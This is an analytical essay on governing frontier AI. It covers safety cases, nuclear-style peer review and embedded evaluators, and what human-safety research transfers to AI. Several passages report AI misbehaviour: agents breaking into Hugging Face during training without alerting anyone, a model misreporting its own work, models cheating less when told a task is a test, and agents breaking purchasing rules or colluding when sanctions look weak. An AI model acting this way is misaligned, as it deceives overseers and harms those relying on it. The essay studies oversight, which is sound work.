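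The practice tasks have to be much easier than the real attack. As with the rare-failure claims earlier, 300 failures in a row show at 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. If the testers had used real break-ins, an attacker with a 1% success rate could also try 300 times and would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Easier tasks leave a margin, but it shrinks quickly as models improve. Suppose the practice tasks take an expert two hours, a real break-in takes sixteen, and the length of task that new models can handle doubles every four months. If a model only just fails the practice tasks, a successor could manage the real break-in three doublings later, or in about a year, so a yearly review could come too late.

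Once a new version passes the practice tasks, the company can no longer use test results to argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards stop people from misusing the model, which is much harder to prove.

Evidence about a model's honesty can also become outdated. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done. A safety case for Astra that reused the earlier model's honesty results would have been wrong.

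### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown that a model can do harm before its release.

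OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to be a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of who would judge the documents. The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Another employee would then look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of the research division or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The company's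 internal oversight bodies could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it.

A regulator makes this decision for offshore platforms, whereas OpenAI's veto holders all work for the company whose models they would be holding back. Three vetoes protect well against one careless executive, but much less against commercial pressure on all three. Mowshowitz would ideally extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it is not concentrated at one level of management.

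The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills this gap. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The post does not explain when the group's review is optional.

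### The missing regulator

AISI has done much of the early work on safety cases for AI, but it has written that nobody can yet produce full and correct ones for frontier systems, because researchers do not know how to argue robustly that such a system is safe. Its open questions include how to word the main claim, how to express confidence in an argument and how far test results generalise. Three researchers at the University of York think the field should learn more from established practice, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out to rethink AI safety cases on that basis.

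AISI could not take the role that Cullen gave to the Health and Safety Executive. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In October, AISI offered help with standards in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) but said it would not seek to impose requirements. The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed legal powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop among the things British regulation lacks.

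AISI reported that Google DeepMind planned to use safety cases for future systems and that safety case methods had inspired a revision of Anthropic's safety policy. The system cards that companies publish with new models contain many test results, but readers often have to work out which safety claim each result supports. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 was closer to a safety case. It used stated claims and evidence to argue that the risk of the company's model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work with catastrophic results was very low, though not zero. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. The report could not have delayed the release of Claude Opus 4, because customers had already been using the model for five months.

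### A safety case that missed the fault

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air pipe. The original design had put fuel dangerously close to hot pipes, and modifications in 1979 and 1989 had increased the danger.

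The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for over thirty years was safe. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The hazards identified included a fire in the area where the actual fire probably started, but the team had badly underestimated its likelihood. QinetiQ, an outside company that was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

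Leveson's related objection to safety cases in general is that an engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop once she has enough for the document.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar in AI. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to rely on loose judgement while companies press them to approve. Dangerous development would then continue with their approval. He also objects that checking each release ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research, and may stop development too late. As a stopgap, he would prefer legal limits on AI research itself, such as a ban on using any model for AI research during the model's first six months.

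His argument is strong for the most capable models, because we can no longer argue simply that they are too weak to be dangerous, and nothing equally solid has replaced that argument. It is weaker for a small model that fails easy tests. His complaint about late checks applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which covers training as well as release. A safety case can do harm only if people treat a poor one as permission, so a reviewer should reject an unconvincing one, however hard it would be to write a better one.

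### Challenge, counter-evidence and revision

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work. Other safeguards concern how people check a finished case.

QinetiQ's failure suggests that an independent reviewer needs to have read the evidence and be willing to object. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

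- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a company that cannot detect subversion will have a clean record whether or not subversion occurred. Apollo should therefore check whether the company can detect subversion before giving much weight to its record.

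Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. However, OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. These terms are considerably better than a signature on an unread report, but OpenAI still influences what Apollo sees.

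The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is meant to uncover evidence against the safety case. Mowshowitz would add a rule that an attempt at misbehaviour counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would help prevent companies from making the common mistake of recording a blocked attempt only as evidence that the safeguard works, when it is also evidence against the claim that the model does not try to misbehave.

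British offshore operators must revise a safety case when the platform changes materially and review it thoroughly at least every five years. An AI model changes throughout its training, so a case approved at the start of a run is partly about a model that does not exist yet. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. Gradual improvement in the model is harder to handle because no single event prompts the company to review the case.

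A shared measure of progress could trigger further testing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI suggested that developers set common thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity can show that a model has improved, but not whether it has learned to hack, so crossing a threshold would be a reason to repeat the tests for specific abilities such as hacking.

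### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Regulators find safety cases useful, as six decades of acceptance show, but there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Operators in British waters have reported fewer serious oil and gas leaks since the mid-1990s, and Britain has had no other disaster like Piper Alpha. But the industry also gained a new regulator and better emergency valves after the Piper Alpha fire, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases.

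Disasters of this size are also too rare for a simple comparison. Britain had one in the 26 years between its first North Sea gas in 1967 and the start of the new regime in 1993. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of none in the following 33 years would be

e^(−33/26) ≈ 0.28.

So even if the regulations had achieved nothing, the chance of the same clean record would be more than one in four. Norway does not make operators submit British-style safety cases for approval, and it has had no comparable disaster since 1980.

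An accepted safety case can also fail to match conditions on the platform. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found that many were not maintaining safety-critical equipment properly.

AI companies could produce more direct evidence fairly quickly, because they start training runs far more often than oil companies build platforms. They could publish how many runs reviewers stopped or changed, and how often a later incident involved a hazard that the safety case had missed or underestimated. If reviewers stopped or changed none of hundreds of runs while incidents continued, the reviews would probably have become the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave described.

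## Nuclear peer review as a model for AI companies

A safety case needs a reviewer who understands the technology, and in a young industry most of these people work for the companies under review. American electricity companies faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute that brings in experienced staff from other companies to help inspect each nuclear plant. In the autumn of 2026, several writers proposed something similar for AI.

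### Two theories of dangerous organisations

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but no clear warning had reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

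The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to argue, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some technologies will produce disasters however hard people try to prevent them. In his terms, a system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see or foresee. It is tightly coupled when one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in. In a system that is both, small failures will sometimes combine into a catastrophe, and an extra safeguard can make things worse by adding complexity. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power.

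Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the electricity grid. Karl Weick and others later summarised what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common as five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes roughly as follows:

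- They worry about failure. Staff study every near miss and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, and they bring in people with different training to argue about what an event means.
- They keep a small group of people who always know the current state of the operation and check whether known causes explain it.
- They practise dealing with surprises, including improvising in teams that have not worked together before.
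- They let expertise count for more than rank, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop the work.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the records of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war. But the records contained many near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and sounded the sabotage alarm. The linked alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin was wired incorrectly, so it signaled fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

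Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the records better. Some safeguards had created new dangers, and commanders had often explained close calls away instead of learning from them. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the officer on the runway improvised exactly as staff in a reliable organisation should. Near misses fit both theories, so Sagan's strongest evidence is about how badly the military learned from them.

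Dietterich applied this research to AI well before the recent proposals. He argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. In 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but another 2,451 alerts, 91% of the total, were false alarms. Officers could cope with that error rate if they had time to check each alert, but an officer with a body camera who is confronting an armed suspect would not have that time.

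Dietterich also proposed that AI systems should watch their human colleagues for complacency or hubris and stop the work if they find either. This seems less promising, because hubris is harder to recognise than a face, and his own example shows how many false alarms a detector can produce.

### How plants inspect one another

Leaders of the power companies later told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that by April and May 1979 many of them had seen the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* had listed common benchmarks, independent evaluations and human factors among its concerns. According to a progress letter to the NRC, INPO made three trial visits between February and April 1980 and two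 official evaluations in May and June, when it had drafted criteria for only 39 of the 80 areas it wanted to cover.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the mature system, in which a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant about every two years. The team includes operators from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room from their own experience. It watches crews handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and training, and judges whether departments work well together. INPO had about 360 staff in 2007, some on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 it borrowed more than 600 other people for short assignments.

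At the end of the visit, the plant's chief executive privately receives a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The company must say how it will correct each weakness, and the next team checks whether the corrections worked. INPO and its members keep the reports confidential. INPO aims for excellence rather than compliance with the law, so a plant can satisfy the NRC and still get a poor rating.

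INPO cannot fine a plant or close it. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's head takes it to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so as of 2007, but suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's evaluations. INPO's board consists of 14 senior executives from member companies, so a chief executive who resists INPO is also resisting peers in the industry.

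The NRC adds a third kind of pressure because it can close a plant. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure eventually worked, but apparently only once the shutdown had made the problem impossible to ignore.

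Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power and critic of the NRC, credits financial incentives instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if the cost of an accident anywhere exceeds the ordinary insurance, so each company had a stake in the others' conduct. This incentive was real, but in 1979 the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor. Companies were probably more worried about public opinion. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, writes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

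### What the performance figures can and cannot prove

According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

INPO cannot show how much of this large improvement it caused. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Over the same years, the NRC changed its rules and the companies gained experience. The companies also had a strong financial motive to improve, since raising output from 63% to 91% of capacity means selling about 44% more electricity from the same plant. INPO's ratings cannot be used to measure its effect, because it raised its standards as the plants improved.

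The figures also measure routine performance, not meltdowns. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. Under the rule for failure-free trials in the section on error rates, this shows with 95% confidence only that the meltdown rate is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. That bound is too loose to show that reactors meet the NRC's benchmark for serious core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

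A smaller case gives better evidence of what INPO itself contributes. Between 1999 and 2003, emergency shutdowns caused by main generator faults rose from about two a year to about five. With around 100 reactors in the country, five a year is an average of one per reactor every 20 years, so no single plant could have noticed the trend. Pooled data revealed it, and INPO began special inspections in 2004. By 2007, INPO could claim only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve.

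The most embarrassing failure was at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck in a similar way before the Three Mile Island accident. In 2002, workers discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had taken years, and both INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors had visited during that time. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture, by which it means values and behaviour that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own safety culture regularly, and resolve any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. INPO's teams have since included safety culture in the standards they apply on every visit.

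### Proposals for an AI version

David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed an AI equivalent in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He would start with a few large companies working in the United States, then expand. INPO depended on borrowed experts, but Victor doubts that AI companies would lend their best engineers or risk their trade secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them enough to stay.

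Bhardwaj proposes that companies evaluate each other's most capable models before release, share safety information securely and agree on limits for certain abilities. Independent auditors would check compliance. He warns that the companies could act as a cartel or use the arrangement for public relations. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulatory body.

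Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to peer review in AI than they were in nuclear power. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies, so helping a company in another region did little harm to their own business. INPO reports that companies kept sharing information after some of them began to compete, but they don't share power marketing data or some cost data. AI companies would find it much harder to separate safety information from commercial information.

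METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because very fast progress could outpace safeguards. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A peer inspector from one of those developers would have seen the evidence Anthropic wanted to hide from them. Peers could probably still review how a company handles incidents, sets its agents' permissions and responds to alarms, since these practices reveal less about how it trains its models.

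An earlier exercise came closer to INPO's pattern without using competitors as inspectors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one containing what the companies had agreed to disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models.

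### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason: outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

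On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto the findings. Other evaluators start with more limited terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

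OpenAI's scheme, introduced in the previous section, is more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that there are no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

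Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks one assessor, Goodfire, is doing what looks much like contract work for OpenAI, with OpenAI's own researchers as the primary audience.

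Both companies link their schemes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September in which AI companies committed to internal controls and outside assessment. The two schemes give very different access, so the accord evidently leaves the terms largely to the companies.

| | Access | Expertise | Sanctions | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Visits about every two years by 15 to 20 people | Permanent staff and peers from other plants | Pressure from other executives, then loss of membership and probably insurance | None on individual plants |
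| Victor's proposal | Not specified | Well-paid AI engineers | Fear of government rules, which he thinks has weakened | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams | Specialist evaluators | None beyond publication | Yes, with redactions METR can question |
| OpenAI's assessors | Varies by assessor, with no internal Slack | Four specialist organisations | None beyond publication | Yes, with redactions and limits on what employees say |
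| White House accord | Left largely to each company | Chosen by each company | No legal penalty | Left largely to each company |

INPO is weaker than the AI schemes on public reporting but stronger on sanctions. It isn't independent of the nuclear industry, whose executives run and fund it, but no single company controls it. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but it still chooses them. An AI company can decline to renew an embedded evaluator's appointment after a harsh report, whereas a nuclear operator in a dispute with INPO has no other body to turn to. In this sense, Victor is right that embedded evaluators lack independence, and a body that served several AI companies would reduce the problem.

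Others object to the size of the teams. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". INPO's 360 staff served 27 member companies, or about 13 each, not counting borrowed peers. A team of six for one company is therefore small but not absurd. But INPO's teams work from detailed written criteria, while METR's team also has to work out what to look for.

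### Safety culture inside the companies

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives an early list of what a safety culture in AI would require. Leaders would commit to safety and invite staff to report problems. Internal boards would review failures, near misses and future plans, and the company would publish its failures. Shneiderman added outside oversight by regulators, auditors, professional bodies and insurers, a mix of pressures similar to those on a nuclear plant.

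David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he oversaw safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the company's main safety framework. In an essay summarised in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he attributes the recent mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" and calls for layers of safeguards to keep inevitable human errors from leading to disaster. This is one person's account, but his role made him unusually well placed to give it.

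OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident gives his description some support, because the company restarted experiments only a day after replacing the system its agents had misused. After Davis-Besse, INPO told plants to resolve abnormal conditions that they could not readily explain. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's staff thought they had explained the agents' misuse of the system.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has tested this claim yet. The number of incidents alone is also weak evidence about culture, as is the number of reports from pilots. A high-reliability organisation would worry more about a count of zero.

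An inspector learns about culture by watching people work and asking them what they do when they are behind schedule. The four assessments at OpenAI instead cover the behaviour of models, the quality of tests and the monitoring of training. None of the assessors has the announced task of judging whether staff feel able to stop a training run, and limits on interviews and on access to internal messages would make that hard to judge. METR has wider access at Anthropic, so it is better placed to attempt such a judgment.

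### Learning and punishment without a strong regulator

Bhardwaj argues that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. The Peach Bottom case supports his argument. Some evidence counts against it, because critics have long called the NRC weak. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the agency of favoring industry and found "high priority" safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. If the critics were right, INPO's members improved a good deal under a weak regulator. But even a lenient regulator that can close a plant is very different from none, and no American agency has comparable power over an AI training run.

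Victor replies that regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules, and that INPO succeeded because it did only the first. The California lawsuit shows why separating them matters, because companies, like pilots, are less candid when they fear punishment. But this is an argument for having two bodies, one for each job, and Victor worries that the American government can no longer intervene credibly.

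Part of the missing pressure could come from insurance. A legislature could require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers refuse any company that fails its peer reviews. It could also make every developer contribute to the cost of a disaster caused by one of them, as reactor owners must. Insurers would have trouble pricing the worst AI accidents, but mandatory membership does not depend on an exact price.

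An AI institute would need to handle confidentiality more carefully than INPO did. Nuclear plants can keep their INPO reports private partly because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports. If an AI institute kept everything private, the public would learn little about a dangerous company until something went wrong, so evaluators should continue to publish their conclusions, as METR does. When INPO learns of a defect that a plant is legally required to report, it must make sure that the report reaches the NRC. An evaluator at an AI company could have the same duty for incidents that state law already covers, and could keep an engineer's candid remarks about her own mistakes out of the report.

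## Where knowledge of people and knowledge of AI systems differ

An evaluator who keeps an engineer's candid remarks out of a public report relies on people's tendency to say more when they don't expect punishment. Nobody knows what would make an AI agent report its own errors, and in the Hugging Face incident none of the agents alerted a person. All eight cases in the previous sections borrowed from work on people, or on plants that people run, and in each case an assumption did not hold.

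| Case | What it borrowed | Use | What carried over | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight in the EU AI Act | Research on people who supervise machines | Direct | Findings on misplaced trust and fading skill | A person who can override a machine will know when to do it |
| Error rates of AI agents | Human reliability analysis | By analogy | Counting defined errors under defined conditions | Errors come from fatigue, stress and poor displays |
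| Second reviewers | Two-person checks and levels of dependence | Direct for people, by analogy for AI reviewers | The arithmetic of dependent errors | Separate reviewers make separate errors |
| Hazard analysis of a coding agent | STPA, STECA and FRAM | Direct for the company, by analogy for the agent | The search for late orders and duties without an owner | Everyone involved is trying to do the job |
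| Incident reporting laws | Confidential reports by pilots | Direct | The case for protecting people who admit errors | The reporter is an individual with a career to lose |
| The Hugging Face inquiry | Air accident investigation and HFACS | Direct for the company, by analogy for the agents | The search for causes behind the last action | The crew cannot forge the flight recorder |
| Safety cases | Safety cases for oil platforms | Direct | Stating the claim, evidence and assumptions | The system stays as it was when reviewers approved it |
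| Peer review | Nuclear plant evaluations | Direct | Visits by people with inside experience | Companies lose little by letting their peers look inside |

Research had already refuted the assumptions in the rows on oversight and second reviewers, so the problem there is that the rules ignore the research. The assumptions about incident reports and peer review concern companies, and where they fail, a legislature could compensate, for instance by protecting individual engineers. In the other four cases, the problem comes from the AI system itself, and changing the law would not remove it.

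### How long a finding stays true

Fitts and Jones found in 1947 that even good pilots sometimes reach for the wrong lever. The finding still holds because human hands and attention have hardly changed since, so cockpit designers can rely on decades-old research.

Leading AI models do not last nearly as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The lead may therefore change about seven times while researchers design, run and publish a study that takes a year.

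Knowledge goes out of date somewhat more slowly than these figures suggest, because customers keep using a model after it loses the lead. Some new leaders also score only slightly higher than the models they replace. Epoch's data put Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, released within a month of one another, at 155.6, 155.9 and 156.2, with uncertainty ranges about ten points wide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index, dated 4 November 2026, which could change the order of some of the leaders.

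How long a finding about a model's behaviour holds matters more for safety. One finding, that models often kept cheating at a task even when the instructions made it obvious that the task was a test, held for four days. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and peralice (2026) repeated the most telling of the earlier experiments on it in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This is a single hand-picked task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a company that had relied on the older finding would have been wrong about the new model from the day it was released.

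### Copies that fail together

Nurses differ in their training and habits, so a badly worded notice will mislead only some of them. Copies of one AI model have the same training and therefore the same tendencies, so a change of wording shifts those tendencies in every copy. The copies don't always act identically, because models usually generate text partly at random.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions were to watch costs, but they also included a state regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the regulation every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine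 was $2,400, the model obeyed 34% of the time.

If a company ran all its purchasing through this model, a sentence from the legal department saying that the penalty is weak could make every copy likely to break the rule at the same time. Human buyers would also react to that news, but not all in the same way. Average compliance across three wordings of the rule and four levels of penalty also varied by model, from 43.5% for the worst to 89.5% for the best. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would do well. Using a mix of models would spread the risk somewhat, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

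### Work at machine speed

Many rules for human work are based on how fast people work. Inspecting a nuclear plant every two years makes sense because working habits there change slowly. Törnberg (2026) writes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI agents can produce scientific work much faster and at a much larger scale than people can, but he offers no measurements.

Reading the messages and files that the agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident would take one person nearly seven months of full-time work, at one minute per item.

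This difference is the easiest to reduce, because a company can make an agent wait, for example by holding a payment or a software change for an hour while someone looks at it. But the delay costs money, and in some jobs, such as stopping a cyberattack, speed is the whole reason for using an agent.

### Blame, law and reputation

Formal penalties are only part of what keeps people to the rules. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) also point to moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation. They argue that AI systems may lack reliable counterparts to these, which would leave only formal sanctions. In their model, an agent that breaks a rule gains some benefit *g* and incurs a sanction *S*. If *S* is larger than the most that any agent could gain, breaking the rule always leaves the agent worse off.

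This assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a share *q*, the agent's expected loss is *qS*, and the sanction has to exceed *g*/*q*. If it catches one violation in ten, the sanction has to be ten times as large.

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and could either compete or quietly divide the market between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion, and a program that monitored the market and imposed sanctions under published rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without a rule and 5.6% of the runs with sanctions, while the written ban made no reliable difference.

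The sanctions worked because the firms existed to make profits and the sanctions reduced those profits. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment shows how sanctions can go wrong. The small fine was $2,400, the same amount the assistant saved by breaking the rule, and the company would probably never have to pay it. Once Gemini 3 Flash had this information, breaking the rule looked profitable, and the model no longer complied fully. When the fine was $7,200 and likely to be imposed, the model returned to full compliance.

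Okamoto and colleagues compare this reaction to that of parents in a well-known study of daycare centres. More parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. But the paper's claim that penalty information lowers compliance in every model is too strong. When the rule was a plain command, five of the twelve models always obeyed it, with or without the small fine.

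Other results are harder to match with human behaviour. When the instructions mentioned that a regulator had fined another company, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%. A user's mention of an urgent deadline lowered compliance, to 9% or less for every model when the fine was small and the rule was stated neutrally. In SPAR-H, lack of time raises a person's error rate because they have to rush, but these agents complied less even though they had as much time as before.

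A few of the violations may be due to vagueness, because the neutral wording, as quoted in the paper's main text, mentions an environmental regulation but not the certificate. The experiment also covers only one purchase, with at most 25 attempts per model in each condition.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents played a game in which each player can contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish the others. The threat of punishment helps keep contributions up among people, but it slightly reduced them among the agents. The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliation, since the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it handed out in the next.

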